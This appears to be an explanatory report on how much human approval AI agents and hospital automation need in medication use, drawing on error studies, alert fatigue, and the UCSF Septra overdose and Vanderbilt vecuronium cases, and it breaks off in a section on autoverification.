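# When AI agents act on medication and other hard-to-undo matters: human approval and full automation

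## AI agents, the steps of medication use, and human approval

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, instead of only answering. These tools can include a hospital's patient records, a drug database, a pharmacy's ordering service, or the controls of a live website. An agent can use them to renew a prescription or delete a file, and some of its actions will be hard or impossible to undo. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions a person must approve beforehand, which a person may check later, and which need no routine check. Medicine has long experience with this question because several people handle a drug before it reaches a patient, and each has a chance to notice a mistake.

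### Advice and action

A prescription renewal authorises a further supply of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Dispensing is a separate act, in which a pharmacy hands over the drug. Suppose a patient takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure and has a week's supply left. Software that only advises might search her record and display a note that a kidney test is overdue. Her doctor reads the note and decides what to do, and no renewal is ordered unless he types the order himself.

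An agent with the same task would retrieve the record, look up the last test result, check her other drugs for interactions using an interaction checker, and confirm that the tablet is on its formulary, the list of drugs its operators allow it to handle. It would then write the renewal and send it to the pharmacy. It might instead escalate, which means passing the case to a person undecided. If it does not escalate, and nobody has arranged for a doctor to review the renewal, the order goes through.

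A chatbot's answer comes from a single run of the model, and the user can inspect it. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, describes an agent as working in a loop: it takes in the current situation, picks a next step, acts through a tool, observes the result and revises its plan. The final output may rest on hundreds of model runs that the user never sees. An early mistake becomes an input to every later step. If the agent misreads the dose in the patient's record, the interaction check, the order and the message to the patient will all carry the same wrong dose. Kantor notes that the tools offer some protection, since many of them are conventional programs whose outputs are not guesses. His article is a short primer and does not measure how often errors compound this way.

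Until recently, most research on medical AI agents did not involve prescribing. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 and rated treatment planning and prescription as absent from about 59 percent of them. By comparison, about 76 percent fully implemented retrieval of outside knowledge. Utah's pilot, in which AI renews prescriptions, therefore belongs to the less studied part of the field.

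Many arrangements are possible between pure advice and independent action. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers treat automation as four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the renewal, software might fetch the record and work out that kidney function has declined, leave the decision to the doctor, and transmit the order once he approves it. The researchers judge any such division mainly by its effects on the person still involved: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

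*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines a more specific scale for medical language models, with four levels from L0 to L3. At L0, a system explains general matters, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1, it extracts and organises information, such as the medication list in a discharge note. At L2, it makes recommendations about a particular patient but cannot act on them. At L3, it is a supervised agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to review and sign.

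L3 agents are meant to spare doctors the work of turning L2's text advice into orders, which takes time and can introduce copying mistakes. But they can also fail in a new way, by calling the wrong function or filling in a field incorrectly even when the plan is right. Ye and colleagues include no unsupervised level in their scale, though they expect later systems to carry out some low-risk steps under policies that people have approved in advance.

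### Where someone can still catch the error

The medication-use process consists of prescribing, checking, dispensing, administering and monitoring a drug. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety website of a US federal health agency, describes most of these steps. A clinician chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. If the order is on paper, a clerk or pharmacy worker has to read and transcribe it. A pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions and releases the drug. A nurse usually gives it to the patient in a hospital, while the patient or a relative does this at home. Staff then monitor the patient's response and adjust the dose.

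In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) measured how much the later steps protect against errors in the earlier ones. They studied 11 units in two Boston hospitals from February to July 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about incidents and read every patient's chart, and their colleagues then interviewed the people involved. The team counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have done so, and found 334.

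| Stage of the error | Errors found | Caught before harm | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Administration | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses caught 86 percent of the errors that were intercepted. They usually handle the last step, so they can stop a mistake by a doctor or a pharmacist, but usually nobody is there to catch theirs. A companion paper on the same hospitals, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), gives the same 48 percent catch rate for ordering errors and a rate of zero for administration errors.

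These figures are over thirty years old, and most of the orders containing errors were handwritten. According to PSNet, electronic records have since prevented some mistakes in ordering and transcription. The weakness at the last step seems to have lasted, since a later analysis of incident reports, *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, also describes administration errors as the least likely to be caught before they reach the patient. The 2 percent figure may be a little low because a nurse who notices her own slip before giving the drug has little reason to report it, but it would take a great many unreported slips to close the gap with ordering.

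An agent's place in the chain therefore matters as much as its error rate. If an agent writes a wrong order in a hospital, a pharmacist and a nurse can still catch the mistake, as long as the hospital keeps both checks and they don't simply trust the order. For the patient with the blood-pressure tablet, only the pharmacist and then the patient herself can catch it.

### Three kinds of oversight, and what makes an action irreversible

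Under prior approval, a person must accept an action before it takes effect. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop", a phrase that people also use for much weaker arrangements. Under review after the fact, actions take effect first, and a person later checks all or a sample of them. Under full automation, no person routinely checks an individual action before or after it takes effect.

Prior approval would hold the renewal order until a doctor signs it. With review after the fact, the pharmacy would receive the order at once and a doctor might look at it the next morning. Whether that review helps this patient depends on whether she has started taking the tablets. If she has, the doctor can still stop the treatment but cannot undo the doses she has already taken. Reviewing one order in ten does not directly protect the other nine patients, but it can reveal a pattern of errors so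 that someone can correct the system.

An action is irreversible if, once it takes effect, nobody can undo its harm in the time available. PSNet gives the example of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding when the dose is too high. If a clinician orders too much and a pharmacist catches the error, the patient never receives the drug. If the overdose reaches the patient, blood tests can reveal it in time for staff to act before she bleeds. If they do not respond properly, she may have a bleed that earlier action would have made less severe. The same wrong order can therefore end in a correction or in lasting injury, depending on how soon somebody notices and what they can do about it. Deleting a database is likewise irreversible only if no recent copy exists.

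Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Leape and colleagues' examples of delivery failures include delays of 6 to 18 hours before a patient with a serious infection received antibiotics. An approval queue can cause the same kind of delay.

### Why a person may fail to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings when most of them are unimportant. A busy clinician can experience both within a minute, dismissing a warning and then signing the order that triggered it. Ye and colleagues name both as hazards of the sign-off that their L3 agents depend on, and observe that these hazards leave gaps in oversight even when the system is reasonably accurate.

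The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Usually the operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

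People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. People also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster and from more variables than a person can. Bainbridge asks on what basis a person can overrule a computer that was given the job because human judgement was not good enough.

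Operators also struggle to take over from automation because manual skill and the ability to recall knowledge decay without use. An operator who has spent months watching also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. In plants run by hand, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Operators of automated systems have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Better automation gives them less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

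Bainbridge concluded that a process should shut down automatically if shutting it down is simple and cheap. She also concluded that a person can handle a failure that leaves several minutes to think, but a failure that unfolds in seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In agent software, the nearest equivalent of that automatic response is a hard stop, a fixed rule that blocks an action whatever the agent or the user says.

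Kantor applies her argument to agents. Today's clinicians learned medicine before AI was widespread, but she worries that their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do. Bainbridge had noticed the same problem in control rooms, where the people supervising machines were former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

The specific half-hour limit probably does not apply to a doctor approving renewals, because it comes from people watching a display on which almost nothing happens, while the doctor must respond to every order in a queue. The loss of skill and context looks more serious, since a doctor who has not seen the patient must either open the chart and reconstruct the case or rely on the agent's summary. Bainbridge's argument also rests on other people's studies, mostly of industrial operators, so how well it applies to medicine is an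 empirical question.

### The general case for prior approval, and against it

The main argument for human approval is that a second person brings knowledge that the first decision lacked. Leape and colleagues report that nurses stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, though they gave such drugs to five other patients. A doctor who sees only the agent's summary of the information it used adds much less. Approval also creates a pause in which someone can still easily stop the action. And it leaves a named person answerable for the decision, though that does little for the patient if the person had no real means of judging it.

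Human approval also brings delay, cost and the inattentive checking that Bainbridge predicts. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 renewals, of which 1 percent are wrong, and a doctor spends two minutes on each and catches half the errors. The review takes about 333 hours and stops 50 errors, or nearly seven hours per error. If the agent improves until only 0.1 percent of its proposals are wrong, the same review stops five errors, or about 67 hours per error. This assumes the doctor still catches half, which is doubtful when 999 of every 1,000 orders are fine. Spending 67 hours to stop one error is reasonable if the error would cause a death, but absurd if it would only produce a duplicate box of tablets.

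To take up less of clinicians' attention, Ye and colleagues favour letting a system act only where it can meet a set level of risk and having it defer on the rest. They prefer 99 percent accuracy on 20 percent of cases to 80 percent accuracy on 80 percent of them. Out of 1,000 cases, the first system would act on 200 and get about 2 wrong, while the second would act on 800 and get about 160 wrong. The first would also send 800 cases back to clinicians, who would then have to find the time to decide them properly.

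## The 2013 antibiotic overdose at a San Francisco hospital

In July 2013, a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra when his dose was one. A doctor had signed the order, a pharmacist had approved it, and a nurse had scanned the tablets before giving them. The software was conventional and no AI agent was involved, but the hospital required prior approval, and this didn't prevent the overdose. The details are public because Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff, the boy and his mother for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

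### How one tablet became 38½

The boy has NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. He came in on July 26 for a routine colonoscopy, according to O'Reilly's *The Error*, an online chapter of the book. At home he took one Septra tablet twice a day. Everybody at the hospital knew this, Wachter says in the 2015 Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, so nobody had to work out a new dose.

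Children's doses often depend on body weight. UCSF's guide for prescribers, *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, sets each dose of this drug at 5 mg per kilogram for a mild or moderate infection. This figure includes only trimethoprim, one of the drug's two ingredients. Each of the boy's tablets contained 160 mg of trimethoprim.

The resident, a doctor still in training, first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, describes the slip that followed. The pharmacist asked the resident to change the entry so that the dose would be 160 mg. The order screen kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 mg per kilogram:

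160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The boy's weight of 38.5 kg is inferred from the tablet count. Each tablet happened to contain 160 mg, so the order came to one tablet per kilogram of his weight. At the guide's 5 mg per kilogram, he would have received about 193 mg, which is between one and two tablets. That may be why the pharmacist wanted a round 160 mg.

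The software flagged the overdose. According to Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, the resident clicked out of the alert, and the pharmacist clicked out of a second one. The resident had taken ten hours of computer training and found the alerts a constant nuisance. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of an alert set off when a doctor ordered Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child.

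According to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, no order at the hospital could go from a doctor to a nurse without prior approval, and the pharmacist in this case had to approve every medication order for the children's wards. He worked with three other pharmacists in a room that Wachter compares to a Winnebago motor home, while alerts came up on order after order.

The pharmacist also had a reason to miss this error. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and overlooked the unit. The pharmacist had asked for 160, and the new order contained 160. He was probably checking that the resident had made the correction, which is easier than checking the whole order.

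### The robot, the nurse and the barcode

Once the pharmacist had approved the order, a robot packed the tablets. UCSF had introduced the robots a few years earlier to make medication safer and give pharmacists and nurses more time with patients, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Robotic pharmacy aims to free the pharmacist, improve medication safety* (2011). Before that, a technician would have poured the tablets from a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. The robot could have caught the error only if somebody had programmed it to reject an absurd quantity.

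Wachter may be too confident about the technician. AHRQ PSNet describes a nurse at another hospital who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. She collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags to give the dose. The patient died within minutes. Handling so much of a drug gives a person a chance to notice the error but doesn't guarantee that they will.

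GBH's public radio report *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) says that the dose seemed like a lot to the UCSF nurse and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. According to the magazine EyeWorld, she had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a vein, so she had little idea how many tablets to expect. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme.

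*The downsides of automating health care*, a surgeon's blog post (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), reports that the hospital's own investigation also found a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. The patient might have objected too, but his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, Salber notes.

The nurse then scanned the first tablet. The scanner correctly showed that the drug matched the order and that the order called for 38 more tablets. A barcode scan can stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug or treating the wrong patient, but it does not check whether the order makes sense. Wachter says that at this stage the barcode's job is "to defend the order". The nurse wanted to know whether 39 tablets could be right, and she took the match as her answer. In *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author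 of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015), Wachter says that the scan ended her concerns.

The boy swallowed all the tablets. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), the staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. Hours after the dose, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care. Wachter attributes his survival to luck, since an overdose of many other drugs would have been more dangerous.

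### How often clinicians override alerts

Clicking through an overdose warning is easier to understand given how many alerts UCSF's staff received. By Wachter's figures, doctors were getting about 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists about 160,000. The bedside monitors in intensive care produced another 2.5 million.

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and leave the order unchanged. Researchers knew well before 2013 that clinicians overrode most alerts. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a 2006 review that reported override rates of 49 to 96 percent. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, gives the same range, with a median of 87 percent for drug interaction warnings. Because the range has not changed in two decades, it probably comes from the old data and should not be treated as a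 measurement of today's systems.

That review also describes a large academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system, redesigned it and cut alerts by 75 percent. If the redesign kept every important alert, about one in three of those remaining would matter, up from one in twelve.

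Recent studies of individual systems show that the override rate depends heavily on the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 (37 percent). The rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 52 percent in family and internal medicine. It reached 60 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because the doctor could see it had caused no problems.

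How hard the software makes it to continue also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a retrospective study at a specialist hospital, compared three levels of alert:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1% |

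The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the software's firmness doesn't fully explain the gap. The researchers suggest that hospitals can handle wrong doses at the warning level, where nearly half of the flagged prescriptions went through anyway. That may be sensible for a dose slightly above the limit, but for a dose 38 times too high it would repeat the arrangement at UCSF, where two people dismissed such a warning.

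Doctors sometimes have good reasons to override an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Primary care doctors overrode more than half of these alerts, most commonly because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. The danger is alert fatigue. As *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains, overriding can become a habit after enough false alarms.

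### What changed, and the price of blocking an order

Seegert reports that UCSF changed both its record system and its internal processes after the overdose, but does not list the changes. The hospital fired none of the staff involved, and its chief executive decided the case had to be published. Wachter proposes going through the alerts one at a time and removing any that people always dismiss.

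Some hospitals now do this routinely. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a team that met weekly to review alerts and staff comments about them. One alert reminded nurses in paediatric intensive care to turn their patients every two hours, and it often interrupted them before they had finished recording the last turn. The team moved the reminder to the nurses' task list and eventually switched the alert off.

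With fewer alerts, the resident or the pharmacist would have been more likely to read this one. A hard stop would have been more reliable, because neither of them could have clicked past it. But hard stops can block treatment that a patient needs. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" on orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the same antibiotic that the boy received. It worked about four times as well as the control arrangement, but the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received one of the drugs late. None of them was harmed. The hospitals later had a pharmacist call the prescriber about such orders instead.

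Some patients do need that combination of drugs, but it is hard to imagine a patient who needs 38 tablets of Septra at once. A hard stop at ten times the usual dose, for example, would hardly ever delay proper treatment. The stop has to be set far enough from ordinary practice that a doctor with a good reason for an order almost never triggers it.

### Checks that depend on one another

Several checks should have protected the boy after the resident's slip. The nurse didn't question the order because she reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist must have approved it before it reached her. The Hospitalist gives the same explanation for the whole chain of errors, saying that each time the software flagged the dose, a person kept it because everyone trusted the record system.

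An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that four checks each miss one wrong order in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one wrong order in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that the first check still misses one in ten, but the second and third people relax because somebody has already approved the order, and each misses half of the wrong orders that reach them. The fourth check is a scanner that only compares the tablets with the order, so it passes every wrong order. Then one wrong order in 40 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1), which is 250 times as many.

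The chance that an error gets past every check depends on how often each later check misses errors that all the earlier ones have already missed. A hospital that tests its checks separately and multiplies their miss rates will think it is much safer than it is.

Only the dose alert checked the order against outside information, the drug's normal dose range. It was right both times, but it could only warn. The robot and the scanner, which controlled what happened to the tablets, relied only on the order. The hospital could have fixed this by letting the alert block extreme doses, or by having someone compare the order with the one tablet the boy took at home. Another person reading the same screen would have helped much less.

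The same pattern has occurred outside UCSF. In another case on AHRQ PSNet, a busy resident who did not know the ordering system prescribed 500 mg of phenytoin three times a day and overrode the alert. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert too, and the patient's local pharmacy did not question the dose. The patient suffered temporary poisoning. The hospital then changed the software's default for phenytoin from three times a day to once, which removed a source of the error without requiring anyone to be more alert.

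An AI agent could easily recreate the problem. A doctor who approves an agent's order based on the agent's own summary is in much the same position as the UCSF nurse with her scanner, because the doctor is comparing the agent's work with itself.

### The errors that the same checks stopped

A single overdose doesn't show how often the hospital's safeguards failed. The same alerts, pharmacists and scanners may have stopped a great many wrong orders that year, but prevented errors rarely get written about. The case is also unusual even among failures. Wachter picked it because it illustrated his argument so well, and he told Perna that he doubted he would have got permission to publish if the boy had died.

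The broader evidence mostly favours the technology. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* cites research that associates computerised decision support with up to 81 percent fewer medication errors among hospital inpatients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a review in which electronic ordering with decision support reduced prescribing errors. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Wachter mentions a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6 percent to technology. He thinks this is too low, because people rarely blame the technology when someone ignores one alert among dozens. Even so, he says he would not go to a hospital that lacked electronic ordering or barcodes.

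Mistakes about units also predate electronic ordering. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Overdose* describes the case of Betsy Lehman, a newspaper columnist who died after a fourfold overdose of a cancer drug in 1994. Her doctor had written the total dose for four days, and the staff read it as the dose for each day. But electronic ordering may make some of these errors more common. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*, a systematic review, includes a 2005 study of a British intensive care unit where overdose errors, some of them potentially serious, increased after electronic ordering was adopted.

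None of these figures gives the catch rate of UCSF's own checks in 2013. Finding it would have required a count at UCSF like the one Leape and colleagues made in Boston.

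## Dispensing cabinets, barcode checks and orders released without a pharmacist

Hospitals have automated much of the route between a doctor's order and the patient. Robots pack tablets, cabinets on the wards release drugs to nurses, and scanners compare each package with the order. In many hospitals, software also releases some orders before a pharmacist has looked at them. At UCSF, the machines carried out a wrong order exactly as written. In 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville died after being given the wrong drug, even though the order was correct and a pharmacist had checked it.

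### Robots, cabinets and overrides

A dispensing robot in a central pharmacy works directly from the electronic orders. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, describe the one at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. It seals single doses in small barcoded bags and attaches each patient's supply for 12 to 24 hours to a plastic ring.

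Ward cabinets keep a stock of drugs closer to the patient, in drawers that a computer unlocks. Pharmacies used to fill a cassette for each patient and send it to the ward, according to Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005). About three quarters of US hospitals that answered a 2020 survey used cabinets as their main way of distributing drugs.

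Normally a nurse opens the patient's profile on the cabinet and takes a drug that a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has verified. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the pharmacist's check, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait. Nurses also use overrides when there is no emergency. AHRQ PSNet's *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (2022) summarises a study of a children's emergency department where this happened frequently. Federal inspectors found that a hospital in Columbus, Ohio, had no system to stop staff from taking out large doses of drugs that act on the brain by overriding the warnings and the pharmacist's approval. The failure affected all 27 patients whose records the inspectors reviewed.

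A dispensing cabinet can release the right drug, but it doesn't control how a nurse gives it. In *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*, most of the errors that could have harmed patients happened when nurses gave the drug, for example by setting the wrong infusion rate or using the wrong route.

### The vecuronium error at Vanderbilt

Most of the public detail about the Vanderbilt case comes from federal inspectors, who visited in the autumn of 2018. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, set out the hospital's failings in its *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018).

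The patient was a 75-year-old woman who had come in on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain and was improving. Two days later she went to radiology for a PET scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered 2 mg of Versed, a sedative whose generic name is midazolam. The order entered the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later.

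Radiology asked intensive care to send a nurse because its own nurses could not monitor the patient afterwards, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who went, was helping across her unit that day, training a new colleague, and already on her way to the emergency department for another task.

Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet and did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it as midazolam. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, she then triggered an override, which opened a larger selection of drugs, and typed "VE" again. She chose the first result, vecuronium, and removed it at 2:59, by which time the Versed had been available under the patient's profile for ten minutes. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those needed to breathe, but leaves the patient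 conscious.

A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to dissolve, while Versed comes ready to use. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name. She told the inspectors she had been talking to her trainee during the search.

A barcode scan would have caught the mismatch, but the hospital had not introduced scanning in radiology and still had not done so ten months later.

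Vaught gave the injection and left. The technicians could see the patient on camera, but not clearly enough to tell whether she was breathing. The emergency call went out at 3:29, half an hour after the vial left the cabinet. Staff restarted her heart, but she showed signs of severe brain injury from lack of oxygen and died early the next morning.

The hospital's operating rooms had a drug that reverses this kind of paralysis. Staff could also have kept the patient breathing with a ventilator until the vecuronium wore off. But everybody believed she had received a sedative and nobody was watching her, so the injection became irreversible within minutes.

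The override had bypassed the pharmacist, and there was no scanner. Every remaining safeguard (the red box, the label, the powder) depended on the same distracted nurse noticing it, so more warnings of the same kind would have added little protection.

### The nurse's fault or the system's

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught within days. Its managers told the inspectors that she had gone past many safety points and neglected basic nursing care, such as confirming the drug and watching the patient after giving it. Prosecutors charged her with homicide. *The Simple Thing Hospitals Can Do to Prevent Dangerous Drug Mistakes*, a notice from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, records her criminal conviction. The case against her is easy to understand, since reading the name on the vial would have prevented the death. She never disputed the mistake, and told the doctors as soon as a colleague showed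 her the vial.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that studies drug errors, put more weight on the system. Its *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* warned that the same type of error "could happen anywhere" because of weaknesses common in hospitals that use cabinets. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* argues that prosecuting nurses will stop staff from talking openly about errors.

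This error had gone largely unreported even before the prosecution. The hospital did not report it to the state, and nobody told the medical examiner the name of the drug. The death certificate attributed the death to the bleed. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error* reports that, after the inspection, the government threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement. The government accepted a plan of correction on 29 November 2018, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

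Vaught may have been careless, and the cabinet may also have been badly designed. The design matters more for preventing another death, because if one nurse is dismissed, the others still use the same search screen. *Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use*, from Hospital Pharmacist's Letter, describes a later case in which an agitated COVID-19 patient received verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Versed. The drug had again come out through an override, and its name also begins with "ve".

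### Changes to the cabinets

Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could take by override. It kept rocuronium, a similar paralytic that works faster, on the list because staff may need it immediately to insert a breathing tube. The hospital judged that delay would do more harm than leaving the drug accessible. That judgement is reasonable, but a nurse can still take a paralytic that no doctor has ordered.

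A more specific warning could reduce this risk without blocking anybody. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Automated Dispensing Cabinet (ADC) Safety* (2019) criticises the warning about urgent orders as too vague, and argues that the cabinet should have prompted for confirmation about intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube. Vaught could easily have believed that her order was urgent, but she would have had much more trouble confirming that a claustrophobic patient awaiting a scan needed a breathing tube.

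Since 2019, ISMP has also recommended that staff enter at least five letters of a drug's name. Typing "VERSE" cannot bring up vecuronium or verapamil, but it won't bring up midazolam either if the cabinet lists only generic names. The nurse would then see no result and have to find out why. The manufacturers Omnicell and BD Pyxis have both added five-letter searches, but hospitals have to opt in, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Hospital Pharmacist's Letter's *Reinforce Safeguards to Prevent ADC Med Errors* warns that cabinet errors still occur despite the newer guidance.

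Hospitals can also give nurses less reason to override by making the normal route faster. *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Esadah, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a children's hospital in Pittsburgh tried this. Pharmacists rearranged their queue so that urgent antibiotic orders from the emergency department stood out. They also began preparing and delivering nearly all the intravenous doses themselves, instead of waiting for a nurse to ask. The share of antibiotic orders that nurses obtained by override fell from 37 to 7 percent. For intravenous antibiotics, the median wait for a pharmacist's check fell from 21 minutes to 7, but the time to a patient's first dose hardly changed (50 minutes before, 51 after).

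This suggests that many of the earlier overrides had saved patients no time. It does not show how many errors the extra checks stopped, because the hospital's records of pharmacists' corrections were too inconsistent to use.

### What bedside scanning achieves

Most studies of barcode scanning have found 30 to 60 percent fewer administration errors, according to Jessurun and colleagues. Their own study covered six wards in Rotterdam before and after the hospital introduced the robot and bedside scanning together. Observers followed nurses without telling them the exact purpose and recorded 3,120 administrations, including omitted doses. The researchers then compared these with the orders, but did not count doses given at the wrong time.

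| Share of administrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Dose omitted | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Wrong dose | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Potentially harmful error | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The total fell by only about a fifth, but potentially harmful errors fell from 44 to 5. That is an impressive result, but it warrants some caution because the study had no comparison group, the researchers themselves judged which errors could have caused harm, and the second round of observations took place in late 2020, during the pandemic.

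It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from scanning. After the change, nurses scanned the drug in 56 percent of administrations and the patient's barcode in only 14 percent. The software let them sign for a dose by hand instead. The robot, which packed each patient's tablets in advance, may have done more than scanning to reduce omitted doses. If so, more consistent scanning could prevent further errors, particularly giving drugs to the wrong patient.

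The Rotterdam scanner checked the drug, its strength and its form, but not the number of tablets. A nurse who gave two tablets instead of one would have received no alert, even though the correct number was in the order.

### Orders that software releases

With autoverification, software releases an order without a pharmacist checking it first, provided the order meets certain rules. The share of US hospitals using it rose from 51.6 percent in 2016 to 73.4 percent in 2023, according to *A 'catch-22' in hospital drug autoverification* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article reports that a working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists found no industry-wide guideline. The "catch-22" is that regulators want evidence before they accept wider use, but hospitals cannot gather that evidence without using autoverification.

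*Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*, by Babcock and Nelson, sets out Vanderbilt's rules for which orders the software releases and which go to a pharmacist. The software always releases contrast agents for imaging, unchanged dialysis orders and infant formula, along with orders from certain areas such as the emergency department. In the adult and psychiatric hospitals, orders that set off a serious warning go to a pharmacist, as do orders for certain drugs, including antibiotics given by mouth or injection. In September 2021, alerts stopped the software from releasing 401 orders, and 187 of those alerts concerned allergies.

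Autoverification can also reduce overrides. Babcock and Nelson found 11 cabinet overrides that month among the urgent orders they examined. In 10 of them, the nurse had taken the drug while the order was waiting for a pharmacist.

#### A simulation at the Mayo Clinic

In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues tested rules for ten common drugs, including acetaminophen, the anti-nausea drug ondansetron and potassium chloride. The rules covered dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions. The rules ran in the background at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals for five days in April 2022, while pharmacists reviewed the same 13,404 orders without seeing the software's results.

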